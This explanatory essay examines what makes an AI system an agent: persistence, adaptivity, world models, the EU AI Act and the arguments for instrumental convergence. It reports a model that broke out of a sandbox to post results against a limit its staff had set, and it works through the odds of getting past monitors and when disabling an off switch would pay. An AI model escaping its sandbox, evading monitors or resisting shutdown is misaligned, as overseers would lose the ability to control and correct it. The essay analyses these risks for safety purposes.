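The difference between the two programs is the one that Everitt and colleagues try to measure, between having an ability and using it for the task. They observe that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness, since it is good to make money but not by fraud. They also regard excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI system that uses unsafe means to reach a longer-term goal. (Which means would be useful for almost any goal is a separate question.)

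A high score does not by itself indicate danger. A game-playing network may pursue victory almost perfectly, but it can only move pieces on a board. If someone opens a window to cool a room, a thermostat will counteract them, but only by burning more fuel. A system can also do harm without being an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. A simple computer worm would keep sending out copies of itself even after every machine had received a fix that made the copies useless, so it doesn't meet the definition, but it could do a great deal of damage before the fix arrived.

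A system that keeps pursuing its goal despite obstacles can be more dangerous, because people often prevent or limit harm by putting something in the way. The added danger depends on how many kinds of obstacle the system can get around and what it can act on. If the goal is good and the obstacle is accidental, the same persistence makes the system safer.

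## Persistence of the process, the memory and the goal

A program that looks for another way to copy files after a server refuses the connection is persistent. So, in a different sense, is a web server that has been running since last March. Definitions of an agent use both senses and more. Franklin and Graesser's "over time" clause requires a process that keeps running, while the memory in Foster's definition is stored information. At least four things go by the name of persistence:

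- a process that keeps running;
- state, meaning stored data, that survives from one run to the next;
- activity that a system starts without anyone calling it;
- a goal that a system keeps through interruptions and obstacles.

### Each kind without the others

A simple web server's process may run for months, returning whatever page a browser requests. But it needn't store anything between requests, it does nothing until a browser contacts it, and if it can't find a page, it returns an error and waits for the next request.

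Some databases are just files on a disk that other programs open when they need a record. Such a file can hold customers' addresses for twenty years, even though no process runs while nobody is using it.

A scheduled job might delete temporary files at 2 a.m. every day without anyone starting it. It keeps no record of previous runs, and if the disk is locked, it fails without trying to get around the lock. The operating system's scheduler has to keep running to start the job, but the job itself runs for a few seconds a day.

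A language-model agent can keep a goal without running continuously or remembering anything between runs. Suppose someone asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails a test. The first repair doesn't work, so the agent reads the error message and tries something else. It keeps the same goal through five failed repairs, and the sixth succeeds. The process then ends, ten minutes after the person started it, and the harness discards the history.

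Foster acknowledges that none of these properties is new by itself: long-running services persist, background programs act without prompting, and planners pursue objectives. He thinks the novelty lies in combining them in one general-purpose system that works in an open environment. Persistence adds little to that novelty, because a digital thermostat already has all four kinds. It runs continuously, retains its setting through a power cut, turns on the heating without a command, and keeps heating when someone opens a window.

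### An agent that lives in a notes file

Suppose a firm wants to convert 300 help articles to a new format. Once an hour, a scheduler starts a harness, which reads a notes file and puts its contents into the model's prompt. The file begins with the goal, which is to convert all the articles and publish none without Maria's approval. Below that is a list of finished articles and known problems. The model converts five articles, the harness saves the updated notes, and the process ends after about ten minutes.

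The work takes sixty runs, or two and a half days. For fifty minutes of every hour, no part of the agent is running. Halfway through, someone could copy the file to another computer or switch to another company's model, and the next run would continue with article 151. Only the text in the file connects the runs, and that is enough for the system to pursue one goal for days.

This is a problem for the criterion of continuous running. Taken literally, the criterion excludes the article converter, which keeps a goal for days, but includes the web server, which has no goal. Franklin and Graesser could reply that the scheduler is part of the system and never stops. But the payroll program also has a scheduler, so it would then qualify too, and it is the program they most wanted to exclude. They could instead require that the goal persist. That would be a better criterion, but it concerns goal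 pursuit and has little to do with processes.

Changes to the notes file can also distort the goal. If the model shortens the notes during the fourteenth run and leaves out the words about Maria, the fifteenth run may publish five articles that nobody has checked. The agent would still convert articles as efficiently as before, but its notes would no longer include the limit on that task.

### Task length and running time

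METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a figure called the time horizon, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the figure, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR states on the page where it publishes current values, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the figure does not mean the length of time an agent can act autonomously.

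METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, a 20% chance for an eight-hour task and an 80% chance for a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is thirty minutes.

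An agent with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A task also does not count as long just because the agent runs for a long time. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them. By this reasoning, converting 300 articles is a short task done 300 times, even if the agent spends days on it.

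METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent must keep track of its work and its goal to finish such a task, so a longer time horizon is indirect evidence that models have become better at both. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the improvement mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that abandons its goal and one that lacks the skill both score zero.

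### From minutes to a working week

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on that set. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

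METR can locate the point where success falls to 50% only if it has enough tasks that the model often fails. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set contains few very long tasks, that their human times are more often guesses than measurements, and that the newest models had nearly exhausted the set. Her example is Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated 50% horizon is about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical method also matters more near the top of the range. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

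In November, METR added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

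The trend in time horizons is more certain than any individual model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Equal multiples of human time also may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

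Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliable performance, which matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone for a week. OpenAI's figures for its own research staff give his objection some support. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had at least doubled since March, but they are far below what a horizon of a working week would suggest. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes such gaps to the messiness of real work, since tasks that a computer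 can mark tend to be tidier.

The same OpenAI data also measure actual running time. The agents' daily work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent working days" of eight hours each, and the latter is about 46 hours. The total can exceed 24 hours because researchers run agents in parallel, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of them were running at least four at once. Because the figure adds up all the agents' hours, it would be just as high if every agent spent its time on ten-minute tasks.

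### What changes on a long run

A system that runs for longer has more time to reach its goal, but also more time to lose track of it. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes both effects in an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After it trained the new model to remember them, the model followed its users' intentions for longer. The post gives no figures for the decline or the improvement.

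The model also often kept trying when it reached the limits of a sandbox, and sometimes looked for a way out, whereas earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user. In one internal test, staff told it to post its results only to the company's messaging system, but the instructions that came with the task asked for a public posting. The model followed the task's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had abandoned that part of the task.

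The model kept following one instruction for an hour while violating another, the limit its users had set, so it only partly kept its goal. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model had lost track of the limit or disregarded it. Training a model to remember its instructions would help in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the outcome is not. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is a company's account of a few incidents with its own model, so it shows that such behaviour happens but not how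 often.

### Four verdicts

Whether a process runs continuously is a matter of engineering style. The article converter, like the payroll program, could sleep between runs instead of ending. If someone killed its process, the sleeping version would stop for good, while the scheduled version would start again within the hour. The programmer could remove this difference by adding a small supervisor program that restarts the sleeping version whenever it ends. To stop either system, an engineer would then have to find whatever restarts it.

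Stored state can make a program more dangerous or less. A payroll program that crashes halfway through a run will pay some people twice unless it has a record of whom it has paid, and the same record helps the firm recover any money paid by mistake. But memory can also spread a mistake. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that the firm always refunds delivery charges, and the agent saves this as a fact. If the harness discards the agent's history after each customer, the firm loses one delivery charge, but if it keeps the notes, the firm may lose thousands before someone reads them.

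Whether a program can start without being called also affects how dangerous it is, because nobody has to start each run. The script that confuses pence with pounds pays the wrong amount once if a clerk starts it on Friday afternoon and notices the total. On a nightly schedule, it could pay out three times by Monday morning. A schedule can also prevent harm, for example by running backups that people would forget to start.

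A goal that survives obstacles and interruptions is danger-relevant chiefly because it gives a system more attempts. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, a system that tries once gets through 1% of the time and one that tries a hundred times gets through 63% of the time. A system that learns from its failures would do better than that. But repeated attempts also give people more chances to notice. If a monitor catches each attempt with a probability of 5% and stops the run when it does, the chance that the system ever gets through falls to about 17%. Stopping the run is enough only if the goal doesn't return with the next one, so someone also has to correct the notes file, or whatever else the next run will read. (Whether a system would try to prevent this, because being stopped would frustrate its goal, is part of the argument about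 instrumental goals.)

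## Adaptivity to the environment

Adaptivity is change in behaviour in response to the environment. A system that repeats the same failed attempt a hundred times is persistent but hardly adaptive. If the definition is read loosely enough, though, every system is adaptive. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh made this point in 1963 in a two-page note, *On the Definition of Adaptivity*. As Abel and colleagues quote him, every system is adaptive with respect to something, and what matters is what it is adaptive to. A payroll program, for example, adapts to the length of the staff list.

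Control engineers came to a similar view. *Adaptive Control Theory*, an article in the Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control, describes adaptivity as a relation between a controller, the system it controls and the purpose someone has assigned to it. Every controller is therefore adaptive in some sense, and people have to agree on a point of view before they can ask how adaptive a controller is.

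### Four levels

| | What changes | In response to what |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | the output | the current input |
| Tuned parameter | a number inside the rule | measured results |
| Learning after deployment | the rule | new examples |
| New means to the same end | the course of action | failure of the old one |

A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule it follows stays the same. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) doesn't count this as adaptation.

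Now suppose a thermostat has to get a room to 20 degrees by 7 a.m. It stores a number m, the minutes it needs to warm the room by one degree, and corrects it every morning:

m ← m + 0.2 × (measured value − m)

If m is 10 and the room took 15 minutes per degree to warm up, m becomes 11. The next time the room is five degrees too cold, the heating starts 55 minutes early instead of 50. The designer fixed everything except m. Such systems have their own branch of engineering, which IEEE's *Adaptive System Theory* describes as the design of systems that adjust their own parameters or structure.

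*A General Theory of Intelligence* describes adaptive systems as solving the same problem differently at different times. A deployed spam filter does this if it updates itself whenever users mark a message as junk. It might let through an advertisement for printer ink on Monday, then block the same advertisement on Friday after forty users have marked it. The designers of adaptive systems still write algorithms, but at a higher level. The filter's developers wrote the procedure by which it learned to block the advertisement without writing a rule about ink.

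No sharp line separates tuning from learning, because a filter's weights are numbers, like the thermostat's m. But the thermostat's designer knew what m meant and could work out in advance everything that changing it might do. *Adaptive Control Theory* accepts that the line depends on which control policies the designer treats as basic, and predicts that "the 'adaptive controllers' of today will become the 'control policies' of tomorrow".

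Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a chart of last year's sales. The charting software is missing and can't be installed, so the agent writes the image file itself, line by line. Miehling and colleagues call finding a new means to the same end "autonomy in means". It doesn't require autonomy in ends, the ability to generate one's own goals.

### Learning without new means, and the reverse

A system can learn after deployment without ever looking for new means, so the four levels are not successive steps. If spammers start sending their text as images, a filter that can't read images may keep learning for months and still miss the spam. It can only put a message in the inbox or the junk folder, and it learns only which to choose. It can't write to the sender or install software that reads images.

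The coding agent is the reverse case. Its weights don't change while it works, but it changes its approach because the error message is now part of its input. Miehling and colleagues call this contextual adaptation. If the harness discards the history, the agent will probably try to use the missing charting software again when the next user asks for a chart.

*Adaptive Control Theory* distinguishes two ways of choosing a policy. An open-loop adaptive controller identifies its conditions and applies the matching policy. A closed-loop controller measures how well its current policy is working and uses the result to choose the next. The article illustrates the difference with a simple servo, a device that keeps correcting its output towards a target. If someone reverses the sign of its input, its corrections make the error worse and it oscillates. A person doing the same task notices and reverses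 their response in less than half a second.

By this standard, both the learning filter and the coding agent are closed-loop, since users' marks measure the filter's performance and error messages measure the agent's. But the filter's policies can only sort mail into two folders, while the agent's can do almost anything a person could do by typing commands.

### What coping with change requires

A thermostat with a switch for heating and cooling can cope with one change because its designers anticipated it. Coping with many changes is harder. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any system that keeps doing well across a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which things influence which, and how strongly, so it can be used to work out what would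 happen if someone changed something.

They measure doing well by regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible one on average. If U is the utility (a score for the outcome), π the system's policy and π* the best policy, then

δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π]

A system's choices can reveal what information it has. For example, a grower's software might decide each evening whether to cover the plants. If covering them costs £2 and a frost on uncovered plants costs £10, covering is worthwhile when the probability of frost is above 20%.

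Suppose someone now tells the software that a heater will run tonight with probability q and prevent any frost. The probability of frost falls to (1 − q)p. The software has no regret, and it covers the plants when q is below 0.5 but not when q is above 0.5. At q = 0.5 the two options must be equally good, so 10 × 0.5 × p = 2, and p is 0.4. We can therefore infer the software's estimate of the probability of frost from its choices alone.

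If the software is allowed a regret of up to 20p, it can switch a little too early or too late, so a switch at q = 0.5 shows only that p is between 0.36 and 0.44. Halving the permitted regret would halve this range.

Richens and Everitt do something similar for every variable that influences the utility, and they also recover which variables influence which. Their theorem has several conditions:

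- The system knows what has changed and adapts without retraining.
- It copes with every "local intervention", in which someone alters a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by setting its value. It also copes with random mixtures of these, like the heater that may or may not run.
- Its decisions don't affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility.
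- The best policy depends on the environment, so that at least some changes call for a different decision.

If regret stays at or below δ after every such change, the policy determines a causal model in which each probability is within γ(δ) of the true one. The error γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly for small δ. The model may omit some weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as those where a variable affects the spread of the outcomes but not their average.

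Conversely, anyone with an approximate causal model can use it to work out low-regret policies for these changes and for any other utility that depends on the same variables.

### What does not follow

Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns systems that can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. It doesn't imply that a thermostat contains a model of the weather just because it keeps a room warm in both January and April. They expect systems that are robust to fewer changes to reveal some causal knowledge, but less of it.

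The result also doesn't imply that existing language models have causal models, because it doesn't show that these systems are robust enough. Richens and Everitt leave open whether current training methods can produce such models, and point out that no system can learn a causal structure that its training data don't determine.

Even for a system that qualifies, the theorem shows only that the policy contains the same information as a causal model. The system may not have a separate model that it consults before acting, just as Kaelbling's compiled circuit doesn't contain a list of goals. The term "world model" can obscure this difference because people use it loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it has been used for learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model.

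The theorem assumes that decisions do not affect the environment, but an agent's decisions often do. For example, a refund agent's payment changes the balance it will have to work with later. Richens and Everitt say the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect the result to hold without it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title describes the result as holding "even under mediation", which means that decisions may affect the outcome through the environment.

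### From changed surroundings to new goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that do affect their environment, keeping the environment the same and varying the goal. A goal here is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. δ is now a failure rate, meaning the agent achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability.

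Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 sub-goals and about 0.05 for goals with 201. An agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

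The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup 70% of the time. Someone tells the robot either to turn left and then succeed in at most k of its next 100 attempts, or to turn right and then succeed in more than k. A capable robot turns right when k is below about 70 and left when k is above that, so its first turn shows which outcome is more likely.

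Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model of their environment. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the policy of an optimal agent whose goals must all be met immediately after its first action.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The researchers hope that people will be able to extract models from capable agents and use these models to check whether the agents' plans are safe, but a coding agent's computer has far more than 20 states.

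The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which every state is reachable, and an agent that can observe everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and to agents that do choose at random if their failure rate is below one half. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising, although the model recoverable from it is less accurate.

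Coping with a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. A factory robot may know that a warning light and a jammed belt always occur together. This is enough to plan for any goal while the environment stays the same. But if someone unscrews the bulb, the robot will conclude that the belt is clear unless it also knows that the jam causes the light and not the other way round.

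### Autonomy and adaptiveness in the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that is designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its environment. Most of the Act doesn't apply to other software. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) says this definition really matters, since fines for prohibited uses of AI can reach 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

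The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret both words. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission interprets autonomy as excluding only systems designed to work entirely under manual control. A system is independent enough if a person supplies the input and the system produces an output that nobody specified exactly. A payroll program seems to qualify, because a clerk enters the hours and the program calculates the pay.

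Adaptiveness is a system's ability to learn in use, so that the same input may later produce a different result. Under the definition, an AI system "may" be adaptive, so adaptiveness is optional. One of the Commission's examples of an AI system is a spam filter that learns from labelled emails before its release and afterwards only applies what it has learned, even though it does not learn in use. A satellite system that uses machine learning to allocate bandwidth may fall outside the definition even if it adjusts itself, provided the adjustments only improve its computational performance.

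In practice, inference decides most cases. The Act is not meant to cover software that follows rules defined solely by people, and the Commission lists four kinds of system that fall outside the definition:

- basic data processing, such as sorting a database or using an ordinary spreadsheet;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions without having learned from data;
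- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average;
- systems that speed up or approximate established methods of optimisation, such as machine learning that estimates cloud processes for a conventional weather model.

The payroll program, the thermostat and probably the cluster controller are therefore not AI systems, while the game-playing network and the language-model agent are. These boundaries are not always easy to justify. The Commission counts expert systems and search methods as AI techniques, yet it excludes a chess program that searches. It also treats many years of established use as a sign that an optimisation system is only basic data processing, a criterion that depends on how familiar the software is rather than on what it does.

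The definition also doesn't depend on how dangerous a program is. A computer worm that follows handwritten rules is not an AI system on this reading, although it could do far more damage than a spam filter. The Act deals with danger separately, through obligations that depend mainly on what people use a system for, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no obligations under it.

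### The test at each level

Like sensing and acting, responding to input by a fixed rule is more than a matter of engineering style, but it doesn't separate dangerous systems from safe ones. Developers can usually test a simple rule before release.

Automatic tuning of a parameter doesn't affect safety if the quantity it tracks never changes, since an installer could measure that quantity once and enter the right number. If the quantity does change, tuning can make the system safer or more dangerous. An insulin pump that tunes its dose can follow a change in the patient's needs that a fixed pump would miss, but a faulty sensor could lead it to give a dangerous dose. A fixed upper limit on the dose would remove much of this risk without anyone having to monitor the tuning.

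Learning after deployment matters mainly for oversight. A frozen spam filter and one that keeps learning may be identical on the day of release, but six months later the developers' original test results are accurate only for the frozen one. By then the learning filter may be catching more fraud, or a firm's rival may have used hundreds of accounts to teach it that the firm's invoices are junk. Learning can directly reduce or increase harm, but it always makes an inspection go out of date sooner. The developers can restore an earlier copy if they kept one, though that won't undo the harm from invoices that nobody saw in time.

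Like goal pursuit, the ability to find new ways to reach the same goal can make a system more dangerous, because it helps the system get around obstacles. An ordinary computer worm enters through a known weakness and can't get in that way once someone has repaired the machine. If the worm could look for another weakness, each repair would only delay it.

Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that this ability is hard to confine to harmless obstacles. The causal model covers whatever influences the agent's results, including a monitor that can stop the agent. If the theorem extends to agents that affect their environment, an agent that kept succeeding however people altered the monitor would have to contain an approximate model of how the monitor works. The same knowledge could help the agent complete its task when a faulty monitor stops it by mistake, or get past a monitor that is working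 properly.

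## What the arguments for catastrophe depend on

An agent that could get past a working monitor would still need a reason to do it. Some researchers think almost any goal could supply one. A system will usually achieve more of any goal if nobody switches it off, nobody changes its goal, and it has plenty of money and computing power. Systems with very different final goals might therefore share these instrumental goals, a claim researchers call instrumental convergence.

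Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave an early version of the argument. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) made it part of a six-premise argument that AI systems could permanently take power away from nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

### The chess robot

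Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about his paper, he predicts that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so almost any alternative is better by the standard of its goal. He later condensed this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

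The other predictions follow in a similar way. Better software would improve every later game, so the robot has a reason to rewrite its own. But a rewrite that changed its goal would spoil those games, so it also has a reason to protect the goal. It has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter because they are useful for nearly everything, including chess.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives. Franklin used the word for motives that a designer builds in, but Omohundro's drives follow from the system's goal even though no designer builds them in. Omohundro expects them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted".

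Judging by its moves, the game-playing network also aims to win, but it has never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it. Its goal may be the same as the robot's, so the argument must depend on something besides the goal.

### What the argument assumes

The first premise is that the system chooses actions for their expected outcomes. Carlsmith calls this agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He applies the criterion of goal pursuit to the system's behaviour, which must be close enough to planning that people can predict it on that basis, and he doesn't require any particular internal machinery. Carlsmith thinks that MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves, meets this criterion and that a thermostat does not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request meets it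 only if it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own.

The outcomes the agent pursues also have to be large or far in the future. Carlsmith's definition of planning doesn't include this, but he considers planners with long-term objectives the most dangerous, because they have time to gain and use power and can accept a temporary setback, such as having to behave well until people deploy them. The corresponding criterion is whether the goal persists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that every goal needs some persistent state, because what to value is an arbitrary choice that the system has to keep track of. One line in the article converter's notes file would be enough to store that choice, even with no process running between sessions.

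The third premise is that the system has what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that its model of the world includes itself and the people who could stop it. Such a system could predict the consequences of resisting shutdown roughly as well as a person could, and it would use that knowledge when making plans. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs this with situational awareness, which means the system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. The nearest criterion is adaptivity in its demanding sense, which requires a system to cope with so many changes that it must have learned what causes what. The chess robot needs strategic awareness to see an off switch as a threat. The game-playing network doesn't have it, because its inputs are all board positions.

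Finally, the system needs the skill and access to act. Carlsmith defines advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at some task that brings power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. He treats access separately from capability, and a system that can only answer questions may still be a planner. This premise draws on the criterion of sensing and acting, but it depends on which things the system can affect.

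A system with all these properties might still be harmless if its goals were the ones people intended. The argument therefore also assumes that its goals differ from those, and Carlsmith describes two ways this happens. Developers may reward something that only resembles what they want. In one case, a program was rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, and its boat circled the same blocks over and over. Or developers may reward the right thing, but the system learns to pursue something else that accompanied it in training. In one simulation of evolution, trees sheltered creatures from predators, and the creatures became so attached to trees that older creatures starved rather than leave them.

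### When interference pays

A small calculation shows how the premises work together. Let G be the amount a system would achieve if nobody stopped it, p the probability that someone will stop it before it achieves anything, and c the cost of preventing this, in the same units as G. If prevention is certain to work, and the system values nothing else, then interfering pays when

pG > c

Suppose there is a 5% chance that an engineer will switch off an article converter before it starts, and that disabling the switch would take as long as converting 20 articles. If the converter has ten articles to do tonight, disabling the switch would gain it 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 articles and lose it 20, so it should leave the switch alone. If it has 100,000 articles to do over ten years, it would gain 5,000 for the same loss of 20, so it should disable the switch.

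The first premise makes the system respond to this comparison. The second makes G large, the third gives the system information about p, and skill and access make c small. If the developers have given the converter a goal that counts interference as a heavy loss, c is large again and the system has no reason to touch the switch.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't require several of the criteria from the earlier sections. He says explicitly that a dangerous planner need not have a written objective function, learn after deployment, or plan continuously. It may have no objective until someone gives it a task. It therefore doesn't need to run continuously, start without being called, or communicate with other agents. The model also doesn't need to control a loop of many steps, since Carlsmith allows planning for a single action. His argument does require the system to work out its course of action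 at run time, which Foster calls policy generation.

Omohundro, by contrast, allows that a system may start with a goal that is only implicit in an algorithm. He expects a system that improves itself to end up writing its goal down as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, because it can't protect a goal that it hasn't made explicit.

Of the six test systems, the payroll program, the thermostat and the cluster controller fail at the first premise because they follow rules that their developers wrote. The game-playing network may pursue a goal, but it models only the board. Carlsmith mentions computer viruses, along with germs, as closer to his concern than a nuclear accident is, because something has shaped them to spread. But they don't plan around the people cleaning them up. A worm can therefore fail to meet the argument's premises and still cause large harm that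 is hard to stop.

Only the language-model agent is a serious candidate. Current models can discuss what would happen if they resisted being switched off, but it is harder to establish whether they use that knowledge when choosing actions. Their skill and access also vary with the model and its tools.

### The lists that safety researchers use

Richard Ngo's essay *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) lists six properties of an AI system that deserve attention: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (judging plans by their outcomes), scale (caring about distant effects), coherence and flexibility. Carlsmith considers the essay the existing analysis closest to his own.

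Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which it can reach a goal without anyone specifying how;
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
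- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the summary. A more agentic system would do all three when given a topic, and the person would no longer need, or be able, to choose the papers.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of an agent, from Russell and Norvig's in 1995 to several for language-model agents, and draw four dimensions from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Bengio and colleagues give the shortest list: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They claim a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so they look for designs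 that leave one out.

The table matches these lists with those of Franklin and Graesser and of Wooldridge and Jennings. The matches are rough, because the terms overlap.

| | Ngo | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bengio and colleagues | 1990s lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a goal | consequentialism, coherence | goal-directedness | goal complexity | goal-directedness | own agenda, pro-activeness |
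| Works out the means | planning, flexibility | underspecification | autonomy | intelligence | autonomy |
| Looks far ahead | scale | long-term planning | – | – | – |
| Knows about itself | self-awareness | – | – | – | – |
| Can affect the world | – | directness of impact | efficacy | affordances | sensing and acting |
| Handles many kinds of task | – | – | generality | intelligence | – |
| Keeps running | – | – | – | – | "over time" |
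| Communicates with agents | – | – | – | – | social ability |

All the lists include pursuing a goal and some ability to work out how to achieve it. The safety lists add distance and breadth, which the 1990s lists lack, and omit the running process and communication between agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which collects the attributes of "agentic AI" from 21 works, does include the ability to coordinate with other agents and systems. Only Ngo's list has a separate entry for self-knowledge, although the argument about off switches depends on it. Chan and colleagues need it less because many of the harms that concern them, such as delayed effects on people nobody consulted, don't require a system to resist anyone.

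"Autonomy" has the least consistent meaning of the terms in the table. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it to mean acting without external direction or control. Chan and colleagues think it mostly corresponds to directness of impact. They describe factory robots that work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, and they call these robots autonomous but not agents. They also quote Russell and Norvig, who say a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of what it has learned. A factory robot could therefore work for long periods without an operator and still have little autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense.

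None of the lists measures danger. Chan and colleagues chose theirs to help people anticipate harm, and *The AI Agent Index* (2025) used it to choose which products to catalogue, without settling on a definition of an agent. Fewer than a fifth of the systems in the index had a publicly disclosed formal safety policy.

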